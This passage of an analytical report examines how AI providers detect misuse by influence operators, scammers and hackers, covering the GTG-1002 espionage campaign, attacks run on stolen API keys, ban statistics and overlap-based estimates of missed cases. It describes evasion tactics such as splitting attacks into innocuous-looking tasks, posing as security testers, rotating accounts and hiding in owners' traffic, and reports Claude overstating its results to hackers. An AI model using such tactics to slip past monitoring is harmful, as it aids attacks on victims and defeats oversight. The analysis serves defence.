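A provider that stops only 6 per cent of campaigns could therefore still prevent a third of the harm, as long as the substitute stays worse. A delay matters much less without a deadline, because the operators can finish two weeks later. It may also happen only once, because a team that has installed its own model can use it immediately next time. *q* can also rise above 1, since a model on the operators' own computers may refuse nothing. In this example, refusals would do more harm than good if *q* were above about 1.11 (1 ÷ 0.90).

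The calculation also treats all groups alike. A police force with hundreds of staff can find a substitute more easily than a lone amateur, and may do more harm. If the six groups that give up are all amateurs, the provider has prevented less than 6 per cent of the harm.

Worse writing may not lower *q* much. In Fish Food, the Russian operation whose posts came from a single prompt, follower count seemed to matter more than the text. The Takaichi operators launched a hashtag in awkward Japanese, which a better model might have corrected at once. But the improved hashtag did no better, because hardly anyone was looking at the posts.

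### How easily operators find another model

The Russian network CopyCop ran a much larger operation on its own models. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* found that the network was probably writing articles with two uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the equipment. CopyCop set up more than 300 websites in 2025, many posing as local news outlets, and began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

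*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites. On 50 of the sites it found text that should never have been published, such as the model's comments on its own instructions. In one article the model had left a ten-point checklist confirming, among other things, that it had condemned President Macron and written positively about Putin. The paper's counts add up to 238 articles with such text, or 9 per cent of the total. Nearly 10 per cent of the articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5 per cent in a sample from the French press.

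Leftovers like these are direct evidence that a model wrote the text. To work out which model, Icard and colleagues had seven models rewrite the articles and measured how much each one changed them, because models tend to alter AI-written text less than human writing. The results supported the link to Llama 3 and suggested that the operators had also used models from the French company Mistral. The leftovers don't prove that losing access to ChatGPT or Claude would make an operation worse, because any model can produce them if no one edits its output, and nobody has compared these articles with ones the same operators wrote using a hosted model. The network's targeted stories still regularly got high engagement, according to Recorded Future, with help from sympathetic influencers.

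Smaller groups can run their own models too. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tested small open-weight models that run on ordinary computers and found that they could keep an invented persona's writing style consistent across contexts. That consistency might also make the personas easier to detect. The experiment shows that a small group could replace a hosted model for this kind of work, but it doesn't show how many groups would do so after a refusal.

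Other Chinese operators kept using ChatGPT even though open-weight models were available to them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes two clusters of accounts whose operators used virtual private networks to get around OpenAI's block on access from China. The first, "Data Center Bandwagon", probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. Its operators posed as Americans and blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips about a power grid operator's auctions, then posted them on X beside links to genuine news stories. They also had ChatGPT write code to automate logins on several social media platforms.

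The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons that accused the United States of seeking technological dominance. The operators asked for the cartoons to show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. Their language suggested a connection with China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for. Most of the posts attracted little or no attention, and OpenAI rated the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale.

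OpenAI called it "ironic" that the operators had used American AI to criticise American AI, and said it could not determine why they had. They may have preferred ChatGPT's English or pictures, or found it more convenient than installing a model. They thought using it was worth the trouble of hiding their location and the risk of a ban. So did a Russian operation in OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), which returned to ChatGPT after a ban while also using other companies' tools for video. This suggests that operators lose something by switching to substitutes, but a small difference in convenience would be enough to explain the choice.

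In the June cases, unlike the Takaichi case, ChatGPT wrote most of what the operators wanted, so they had little reason to leave. It refused to write inflammatory attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li. When one user asked for a design for a system to monitor people's posts, it gave general advice about storing data but none about collecting it. OpenAI does not report whether the operators got the attacks or the missing advice elsewhere. However, OpenAI found that accounts spreading false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data had not posted any text that appeared to come from its models. Those accounts were probably part of the same network as "Tech and Tariffs", so the network seems to have had another source of text, whether human or AI.

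The 90 per cent in the calculation can't be estimated from these cases. The Takaichi campaign involved one organisation with large resources, and CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* points out that OpenAI had evidence of only a single account. The organisation may have been using local models long before October, in which case the refusal did not push it towards them. The two-week gap before the status report doesn't show that the refusal delayed anything either, because nobody knows when the operators had planned to start. The case is also unusual because the user came back and described what had happened. A provider can't distinguish actors who give up after a refusal from those who switch to another model, since both stop sending requests.

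### What an immediate ban would have hidden

If OpenAI had banned the account in mid-October, it would have had a record of a refused request and a closed account, and it might have looked as if OpenAI had prevented the campaign. Because the user came back, OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead and got a hashtag it could use to find it.

The user's reports also described a much wider programme of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party, with 300 operators in the user's province, similar teams in others, and more than 100 tactics. Some of the claims matched public evidence. According to one report, operators had faked the death of the dissident Jie Lijian with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone. The US broadcaster Voice of America had reported rumours of his death in 2023. According to another, operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo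 into arguing on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted his account by late November 2025, but OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the reason.

Much of this activity needed no AI, and an AI company could not have stopped it directly. According to the user, operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements broke the law, and had sent a social media platform forged documents from a US county court. The platforms could use this information better than OpenAI could. X, for example, has the complaints against Hui Bo and could check whether the accounts that filed them were connected.

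The scale of the programme is a poor guide to its influence. The user reported that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3 per cent, had received more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI's policy newsletter, *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, argued that low engagement did not matter because the reports revealed a standing organisation that could keep going. This argument is reasonable for harassment, because threats to dissidents or their families can cause serious harm even if nobody shares a post. It is less convincing for the Takaichi campaign, which was meant to change Japanese opinion and needed an audience to do so.

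OpenAI does not say whether it left the account open on purpose. Lyngaas, in *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, reports only that OpenAI banned the user after discovering the activity. OpenAI was checking the campaign's posts by late November, but it does not say when it first became suspicious or when it banned the user. The user may have kept access for those two weeks because a single refusal did not lead anyone to review the account.

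The ban's timing would also have mattered less for reports the user submitted before mid-October, because OpenAI would probably still have had them in its records and an investigator could have read them after closing the account. OpenAI does not date most of the reports it describes, so it is unclear how much of the wider programme came to light only because the user returned.

When a provider can choose whether to wait, the harm from waiting depends on what the user gets from the model in the meantime. Here the user mainly got better prose for internal reports, while ChatGPT kept refusing the planning. A few more weeks of that probably did little harm compared with the value of what the reports revealed. In Date Bait, the romance scam in Indonesia, the scammers were using ChatGPT to write to victims who were still paying, so each day of waiting could have cost somebody money. Waiting is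 also risky in a case like Takaichi's, because the model might not refuse the next harmful request.

Operators could learn from published accounts of such reports to stop writing them with ChatGPT, but not all had stopped by the middle of 2026. The Russian operators of Dark Clark used ChatGPT to report on a hoax they claimed to have carried out in Peru in May, about three months after OpenAI published the Takaichi case.

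## Hacking campaigns run on stolen AI accounts

OpenAI learned that the Takaichi campaign had gone ahead only from a user's report. A provider can see much more of a hacking campaign if the hacker has an AI model carry out the attack. The hacker does this with a coding agent, a model connected to tools that let it act on computers. The agent sends a command to the target's system, reads the result and chooses the next command. The commands and results all pass through the model, so the provider's records can show which organisation the hacker attacked, whether the attack worked and what data they took.

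A hacker who only asks for code leaves much less evidence, as OpenAI found with the developer of password-stealing software.

### The first published case

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, that used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of these organisations.

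Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, trying stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence that Anthropic published, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. If the shortest times are paired with each other, and the longest likewise, the operator's share of the time was 3 or 4 per cent (2 ÷ 62 and 10 ÷ 250 minutes). Anthropic puts the human share of the whole campaign higher, at 10 to 20 per cent, possibly because that includes setting the campaign up.

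The speed of the requests was itself evidence, since at times the group sent several a second, far more than a person could type. But the group had also divided the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate, and had told Claude that it worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Real security firms give similar instructions. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, though by then the group had launched its campaign. This supports Anthropic's decision to review accounts as well as single requests. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning affected organisations.

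Even a complete record of what Claude did would have needed checking, because Claude sometimes told the hackers it had obtained passwords when those passwords did not work, or presented public information to them as a secret discovery. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude. Some evidence suggested that the hackers later handed their access to other teams, and if those teams worked without Claude, Anthropic could not see what they did.

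### Three campaigns on other people's keys

Anthropic could respond to GTG-1002 by banning accounts, but in three of the cases it published in September 2026, the hackers used API keys stolen from other customers. Anthropic says a hacker can sell a stolen key, use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and disguise the activity as the owner's.

In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist, tracked as GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The hacktivist kept a list of 42 targets and broke into at least 14. The stolen data included details of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some showing users' political opinions. The hacktivist built a search engine that combined this material with tens of millions of rows of other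 data, some from earlier leaks, and published the search engine on anonymous websites. Visitors could search by name for people connected with a political movement.

This campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist found keys that companies had exposed by mistake and spread the work over them so that it blended in with the owners' traffic.

GTG-50014 covers several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. The groups stole AI keys during several break-ins and used one key for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed a digital identity company, continued an attack on a non-profit and worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards.

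In one break-in, these affiliates started with a single token stolen from a developer and had full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. (A token lets its holder use an account without entering the password.) In another, they took more than 2,100 sets of tokens belonging to over 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

The third case, GTG-50020, involved a Russian-speaking actor who had previously stolen data from hotel booking and financial technology platforms. The actor tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over the vendor's keys to several providers' models, then used stolen keys to continue attacking the vendor and unrelated targets. In a follow-on campaign, the actor attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt to reach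 it failed. Anthropic does not say how many of the companies the actor broke into.

### Why the provider sees the attack but not the attacker

When an attacker uses a stolen key, the provider can have a good view of the attack but be misled about who is behind it. Anthropic might have been able to read the commands sent to a political party's website, but the name and payment details on the account belonged to an innocent customer, who might be in another country and have no connection with the party.

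Stolen accounts also make it harder for the provider to act. Suppose a stolen key belongs to a hospital, which uses it to run an appointments assistant. If the provider disables the key, patients can't use the assistant until the hospital installs a new one. If the provider contacts the hospital first, the attack continues in the meantime. Blocking only the harmful requests would keep the assistant running, but GTG-1002's requests looked legitimate individually. The hospital's account may stay open throughout, so a count of banned hacking accounts can leave out such a campaign.

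The owner's ordinary traffic can also hide the hacker's. Suppose the hospital's key handles 50,000 requests a day and 500 of them (1 per cent) come from a hacker. A reviewer who read 100 requests at random would have about a 37 per cent chance of seeing none of the hacker's (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the hacker spread the 500 requests evenly over five such keys, a reviewer who read 100 requests from any one key would have about an 82 per cent chance of seeing none (0.998¹⁰⁰).

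A provider can do better by looking for changes in how a customer uses a key. A customer that has only used its key to answer patients' questions has no obvious reason to start testing other companies' logins. The same change would stand out much less at a security firm, or at an AI vendor that tests models, such as GTG-50020's first victim in the industry.

Network addresses can help too, but they can be misleading when an attacker is working from inside a victim's cloud. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up AI agents there. The agents compromised thousands of credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) in under six hours. Tracing that traffic would at first have led an investigator to the victim.

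Anthropic does not say how it discovered any of the three campaigns. The month and the three weeks of use are the best public evidence of how long hackers can operate on stolen keys, and they suggest that monitoring was slow. But the hacktivist used many keys, so Anthropic or the owners may have shut some down earlier without ending the campaign.

### What Google and Microsoft found

No outside investigator has confirmed these three cases in full, but other companies have found the same kind of theft. Google owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for the victims, so it often sees parts of an attack that an AI provider doesn't. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November, defines "LLMjacking" as the theft of access to large language models. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the investigations covered several cloud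 and model providers, and that the victims included banks, retailers and transport companies. Some of them faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google put the cost to some businesses at up to $1 million.

The thieves have begun to specialise. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that some groups break into companies while others, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", pool and resell the stolen access. The traffic a provider sees on one stolen key may then combine the owner's requests with those of many strangers.

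Google's investigations are strong evidence that theft of AI access is a problem across the industry, but weaker evidence that most users of the stolen access are hackers, because a mixer's subscribers may just want a cheap chatbot. Anthropic's cases provide more of the support for the claim about hackers.

Hackers also get access to AI models without stealing accounts. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described a group linked to China that had targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia. The group used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Google recommends that providers learn to recognise the network infrastructure these pools use.

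In the same report, Google described criminals who planned a mass attack using a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google had high confidence, based on the style of the attack code, that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw. It did not believe the model was Gemini and did not name another. Google worked with the software's maker to deal with the flaw and may have prevented the attack, without needing to know which model or whose account the criminals had used.

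Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) found that people typically still run cyberattacks themselves and use AI to research targets, write malicious software and sort stolen data. Anthropic says that AI directly executed or coordinated most of the hacking operations in its September report, though people still chose the targets and reviewed the results. These accounts are compatible because Anthropic was describing notable attacks rather than typical ones. If Microsoft is right, most hackers, like scammers, still leave an AI provider with evidence of preparation but little evidence of the break-in.

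Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2026) lists AI capacity among the things hackers steal. Microsoft also argues that companies can find otherwise invisible attacks by comparing signals from devices, logins, cloud systems, email and networks. It sells security products that do this, so it has an interest in the conclusion. In the stolen-key cases, though, separate organisations held the relevant records, and a product used by only one organisation could not have combined them all.

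### Who holds the missing facts, and how fast they would have to act

The table covers four parties that could add to what the AI provider knows. The times are estimates based on the speed of the published attacks.

| Party | What it can find out | What it can do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the stolen key | Whether its own staff or software made the requests | Cancel the key | Minutes to prevent resale; hours to protect the next target |
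| Organisation under attack | Which logins are genuine; whether data has left | Block access and replace passwords and tokens | Two to three hours in the fastest published cases |
| Cloud host | Who rents the attacker's machines, or which customer's machines the attacker has taken over | Suspend the machines and preserve records | Hours to interrupt an attack; days to hinder the next one |
| Telegram | Which accounts receive or sell stolen credentials | Close groups and preserve records | Minutes or hours, before someone uses the credentials |

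The owner of a stolen API key only has to check whether the usage is their own, but may not think to do so. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reported that somebody stole one of its keys in March 2026 and used about $600,000 worth of credits over the next three weeks.

METR missed the theft partly because its own tests often use a lot of computing and produce odd error messages. Its dashboard did not show all staff the requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding usage limits. The provider had also given METR free credits, so no alarming bill arrived, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key. METR eventually realised that the extra use did not come from a test, removed the researcher's access, replaced the exposed credentials and alerted the provider. The order of events suggests that the provider had not recognised the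 theft either, or at least had not told METR. METR does not say what the thief used the models for.

Spending alerts, which METR has since added where it can, work best against thieves who spend heavily. If a company normally spends $5,000 a day on a model and sets an alert at $10,000, a reseller who adds $29,000 a day will set it off within hours, but a hacker who adds $200 a day raises the bill by 4 per cent, which looks like ordinary variation. The hacktivist used many keys, which would have made each owner's increase even smaller.

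The organisation under attack can see logins and data leaving its systems, but it has very little time to respond. Suppose a classifier flags an attack after 10 minutes, a reviewer takes an hour to confirm it, and the provider takes another hour to reach the right person at the target. If that person blocks the attacker 30 minutes later, the attacker has had 2 hours and 40 minutes, which is most of a three-hour break-in. The provider could cut off the stolen key as soon as the reviewer confirmed the attack, after 70 minutes, but an attacker with more keys could carry on. Other attacks leave even less time. Microsoft has warned that AI has cut the time an attack takes after the first break-in to minutes (Coker 2026, *Microsoft*).

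Only the target of a hacking campaign can finish cleaning up after it. The hacktivist left hidden ways back into victims' websites and tampered with at least one victim's backups so that restoring them would let the hacktivist back in. Cancelling every stolen AI key would not have removed this access.

A slower response can still protect later victims. If the hackers who took 2,100 sets of tokens in 34 hours worked at a steady pace, stopping them after 24 hours would have saved about 600 sets. GTG-50020 used much the same method against each of its thirty targets. If it attacked them one at a time and at an even pace, a warning sent after the first day could have reached about 22 companies before they were attacked. The AI provider may notice such a pattern first, because one user's commands name many targets. It can then warn the targets, subject to the laws on sharing threat data, before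 it knows who the attacker is.

A warning can also arrive before any break-in. In May 2026 METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to the most advanced models. It turned off nearly all its public-facing services and staff access to sensitive data while it investigated. As far as METR could tell, the hackers did not get any non-public data. Nothing published connects them with GTG-50020, although their apparent goal was similar.

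Cloud hosts and Telegram could have disrupted the supply of stolen credentials. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate rented ten machines from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and used them to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. The system sent the working credentials to a Telegram group in real time. AWS had the customer's registration details and could measure the unusual volume of downloads, though it would not normally inspect what the customer did with the files. Telegram had the group's member list and also hosted the channel where the same affiliate sold stolen card data.

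In September, Anthropic published identifiers for Telegram groups and network addresses that the hackers had used, and it says it worked with industry partners and victims. It does not say when it sent them the information or whether AWS or Telegram acted on it. The identifiers were published too late to prevent the break-ins, but they could still help investigators find accomplices and other victims.

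### Making stolen keys less useful

Hackers have many keys to choose from. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security company Truffle Security found 2,863 working Google keys on the public internet. Developers had published them as harmless billing identifiers, but the keys also gave access to Gemini. Demand for access is also high. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* (2026) reports that researchers' decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI systems in December 2025 and January 2026.

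Smith reports in *AI Token Jacking* that the security research group Unit 42 found criminals feed stolen keys into unofficial resale services within minutes of getting them. An owner who discovers an exposed key the next day is therefore probably too late to prevent its misuse. In one case, the charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim contained the problem.

Providers can reduce this risk without identifying any hackers. Truffle Security (2026) reports that on 19 June 2026 Google's Gemini service began rejecting standard keys with no restrictions on their use. Google also planned to replace standard keys with a different kind of credential by September. The first change stops a key published for another Google service from accidentally working on Gemini. It does not protect a key that was created for Gemini and then stolen in a break-in, as were the AI keys taken by the suspected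 ShinyHunters affiliates.

For those keys, a provider could offer spending limits and let owners restrict which network addresses can use a key. An address restriction would stop a thief from using a copied key on another computer. It would do little against the attacker in Google's September case, who ran the agents from inside the victim's cloud.

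## A study of 832 banned accounts and the cases that bans do not count

Anthropic reported the campaigns run on stolen keys because they were notable, so they are a poor guide to what most hackers do with Claude. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) takes a broader view by analysing 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

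### How Anthropic chose and coded the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through its automated safeguards and its threat intelligence team's investigations. The study does not report how many came from each. The 832 are only some of the accounts Anthropic banned for hacking that year, because the researchers kept just those with enough detail to show which methods the user had tried.

For each account, the researchers summarized the activity, picked out the techniques in the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. ATT&CK sorts techniques under 14 "tactics", such as getting into a system or stealing data from it. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. Because they worked from the summaries, they would have missed any technique a summary left out.

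Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for what the model and its interface could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. They added the three parts because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score therefore measures how worrying an account is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

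### What the hackers used Claude for

The most common use fell under ATT&CK's "Malware Development" category, which applied to 560 accounts, or 67.3 per cent. In this study, the category also included custom scripts, tools for managing many accounts automatically, and code to stop websites recognising a browser. The wider category, "Develop Capabilities", applied to 574 accounts, or 69 per cent. Almost 65 per cent of the users had Claude help disguise files or code, and about 55 per cent wanted to get past or switch off security software.

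Far fewer used Claude for work inside a network they had already broken into. For example, 54 accounts (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement, or getting from one computer to others on the same network. Those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. These figures fit Microsoft's finding that people typically still run cyberattacks themselves and use AI for support.

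The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. GTG-1002, the Chinese group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, used 30 techniques and got the maximum risk score of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because it had Claude link the steps of an attack and carry them out.

The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second. The use of Claude to find accounts inside a victim's systems rose 8.9 per cent, while its use for phishing fell 8.6 per cent. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), took the fall in phishing as a sign that hackers had moved on to more significant uses. They may have, but phishers could also have switched to other models or become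 harder to catch.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. A short calculation shows how much better it would have to be to explain all of it. For every low-risk account, the study contained about half a higher-risk account in the first six months and 1.28 in the second:

0.335 ÷ 0.665 ≈ 0.50

0.561 ÷ 0.439 ≈ 1.28

If hackers had not changed, a higher-risk account's chance of being in the study, relative to a low-risk account's, would have had to rise to about 2.5 times its earlier level (1.28 ÷ 0.50). That would be a big improvement in six months, so I think some of the increase is probably real. However, the risk score depends partly on ratings from Anthropic's classifiers, so a change to the classifiers could raise scores even if users behaved the same.

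Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers to detect the techniques associated with high risk scores. A repeat of the study might therefore find more high-risk accounts even if hackers had not changed their behavior.

### Why these figures give no detection rate

A detection rate is the number of offenders caught divided by the total number of offenders, and the study gives only the first number. If 1,000 accounts had used Claude for hacking that year, the 832 banned accounts would be 83 per cent of them. If 10,000 had, they would be 8 per cent. In both cases, 67.3 per cent of the banned users would still have worked on malware or similar tools.

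The hackers that Anthropic missed may also differ from those it caught. Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that more skilled hackers may choose open-weight models or other providers to avoid its monitoring. The firm concludes that the data probably understate what the most capable attackers do. This is plausible, though at least one state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, was willing to use Claude.

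OpenAI counts networks instead of accounts. In October 2025 it said it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. This total covers scams and influence operations as well as hacking, and includes only cases that OpenAI made public. A "network" can be a whole scam centre or one programmer with a few accounts, so comparing the 832 accounts with OpenAI's total doesn't show which company catches a larger share of its offenders.

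Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, while *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 for the same months a year earlier. The two totals may count different things, because the 2026 page lists breaches of Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions among the grounds for action, and the 2025 page mentions only its usage policy. The 17-fold increase therefore does not necessarily mean that Anthropic became that much better at stopping misuse.

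One organisation can also hold thousands of accounts. Anthropic attributes nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and says Alibaba used Claude's answers to train its own models.

Appeals don't show how many bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11 per cent of the appeals but 0.4 per cent of all bans. The rate of false positives could be higher, because some innocent users will not have appealed.

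Ban counts are an even worse measure of the harm prevented. A hacker adds one to the total whether Anthropic bans them before or after a theft, and may carry on with another model in either case.

### Users who come back

A provider's ban count also rises when banned users come back and are banned again. Someone who returns nine times and loses the new account each time adds ten bans to the count, while someone who gives up after the first ban adds one.

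The clearest example is the virologists' platform, whose operator returned within days of the bans in May 2026. Anthropic had also worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, but within weeks the operator was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. According to Anthropic, when Alibaba lost its first pool of accounts, it quickly moved its traffic to a second without needing to open new ones.

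A case from Bangladesh is weaker evidence. One person used 29 Claude accounts to produce false Bengali-language news supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. Anthropic says the operator rotated through the accounts to evade usage limits and detection, but does not say that it had banned any of them before the operator moved on. The rotation could still have made the activity harder to notice. The operator's software requested headlines in batches of 15 and produced at least 1,500 headlines. That is about 100 batches, or three or four per account if the operator spread them evenly.

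OpenAI has also seen users return. It says scam centres "very often" try to restart after a disruption and change some of their behaviour, probably to avoid further detection. The Russian operation "Stop News", which OpenAI first disrupted in 2024, came back with far fewer AI-generated images and more scripts for short videos. But it was still writing for websites that posed as the same news outlets as before, which gave investigators a way to recognise it.

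These cases don't show how many banned operators return. If a provider bans 100 operators and later recognises 30 of them, the other 70 may have given up, moved to another model or come back without the provider noticing. The provider is least likely to recognise returning operators who change their behaviour the most.

### Estimating missed cases from overlap

A provider could estimate how many cases it misses by comparing its list of known cases with someone else's. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second group and see how many are marked.

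Suppose that a provider finds 60 operations that misused its model in a year. Its partners, such as social media companies and outside researchers, independently find 40 operations that used the same model, and 12 are on both lists. The provider has therefore found 12 of the partners' 40, or 30 per cent. If it found the same share of all operations, its 60 are 30 per cent of the total:

60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

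The table fills in the rest.

| | Partners found | Partners missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider found | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Provider missed | 28 | 112 | 140 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The two lists together contain 88 operations, and an estimated 112 more went undetected, for a total of 200. This total is rough because it depends heavily on the overlap between the lists. It would be 300 if 8 operations were on both lists, and 150 if 16 were.

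The method works only if being on one list makes an operation neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Tips break this rule. Suppose that the partners tell the provider about ten operations it would otherwise have missed. The provider's list grows to 70 and the overlap to 22:

70 × 40 ÷ 22 ≈ 127

The provider has now found 22 of the partners' 40 operations, so it appears to have found 55 per cent of all operations. It has actually found 35 per cent, because the total is still 200. The tips raised the actual share by five percentage points and the apparent share by 25.

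Such tips are a normal part of the work. They led Anthropic to two of the nine influence operations it reported in September 2026. All Eyes on Wagner supplied the tip in the Central African Republic case. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, and Anthropic then found a Claude account mass-producing political posts. Anthropic says it found the other seven through its own detection systems and investigations.

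A provider that records where each case began can leave out those that started with a partner's tip. But this could make its detection look worse than it is, because the provider might have found some of those cases by itself a week later.

Even without tips, both sides may find the same careless operators. Suppose 30 operations are conspicuous. The provider finds 20 of them and the partners find 12, with 8 on both lists. Another 280 are well hidden, and the provider finds 40 of these and the partners 28, with 4 on both lists. The lists still contain 60 and 40 operations with 12 in common, so the formula still gives 200. But there are really 310 operations, and the provider has found only 19 per cent of them.

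Early bans cause the opposite error. If a provider stops an operation before it posts anything, a social media company has nothing to find, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate of missed cases becomes too high.

The partners' list also has to exclude operations that never used the provider's model, but a social media company often can't tell from a post whether an operation used it. If 15 of the 40 operations on the list had used a different model or none, the correct calculation would be 60 × 25 ÷ 12 = 125, and the provider would have found 48 per cent.

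Matching the lists takes work too, because companies give the same actor different names. Anthropic exposed an influence operation in 2025, and OpenAI linked it to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI could make that link only because Anthropic had published enough detail. If investigators missed two of the 12 matches in the example, the estimate would rise from 200 to 240.

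Neither the study of 832 accounts nor OpenAI's October 2025 report includes such an estimate. An outside body could not make one from the 832 accounts because the researchers anonymised them, so nobody else can check which ones also appear on another list. The providers could compare their lists privately or give an auditor access to both.

Anthropic has described one search that comes closer to measuring what the company misses. It examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have served harmful purposes. The search apparently selected users by institution, so it could find work that no classifier had flagged. If Anthropic reported what share of the worrying projects its classifiers had already flagged, that would be a detection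 rate for this small group, though only for users whose institution it could identify.

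## Systems for sharing scam and threat signals between companies

A provider can learn how much it missed by comparing its old cases with another company's, but companies have to warn one another within hours or days to interrupt a scam that is still running. Some warnings go directly from one company to another, as WhatsApp's tip to OpenAI did. Others go through standing systems in which many companies exchange signals in bulk. The Global Signal Exchange (GSE), run by the British non-profit Oxford Information Labs with Google as co-founder, pools data on scams and other cybercrime. The Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange (FIRE) connects banks with Meta. Lantern, which belongs to an industry group called the Tech Coalition, deals with online child sexual exploitation and has published the most about its rules and results. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded by large AI developers,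 runs an information-sharing agreement among its members.

Such systems save companies a lot of negotiation. Salivio (2026), in *Global Signal Exchange flags fake FIFA domains early*, quotes a Meta manager, Raúl Burgos, as saying that two organisations normally need two years to agree a data-sharing deal. Lantern's 35 participants would need 595 deals (35 × 34 ÷ 2) if each pair had to make its own.

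### How a web address passes through a system

Suppose an investigator at an AI provider finds the address of an investment site in a scammer's requests. Before sharing it, the investigator has to check that the site is the scammer's. Scammers often imitate real firms, so the same requests may contain the real firm's address, and sharing that would harm an innocent business. Lantern requires companies to do a manual check like this before they upload anything.

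The investigator then enters the address in a form that other companies' software can read. Lantern runs on ThreatExchange, a platform Meta built. Meta's *Get Started with ThreatExchange* says users can share over 80 types of record, including full web addresses and domains, the names that site owners register. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, each signal also needs at least one tag from a common list, which helps recipients decide what to look at first. The sender can add a tag for any other platform the offender seems to use.

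In the GSE, the sender also chooses who gets the data. Oxford Information Labs' *About the Global Signal Exchange* explains that a member can share signals with a single partner, share them anonymously, or pool them with other members' data.

Next, the recipient looks for the address in its own adverts, posts and profiles. Scammers can give each target a link with a different code at the end, so a search for the full address may find only one message. A search for the domain would find them all, but if the scammers built their site on a free service that thousands of honest shops also use, it would find the shops too. The company's servers can't run either search on end-to-end encrypted messages unless users have reported them.

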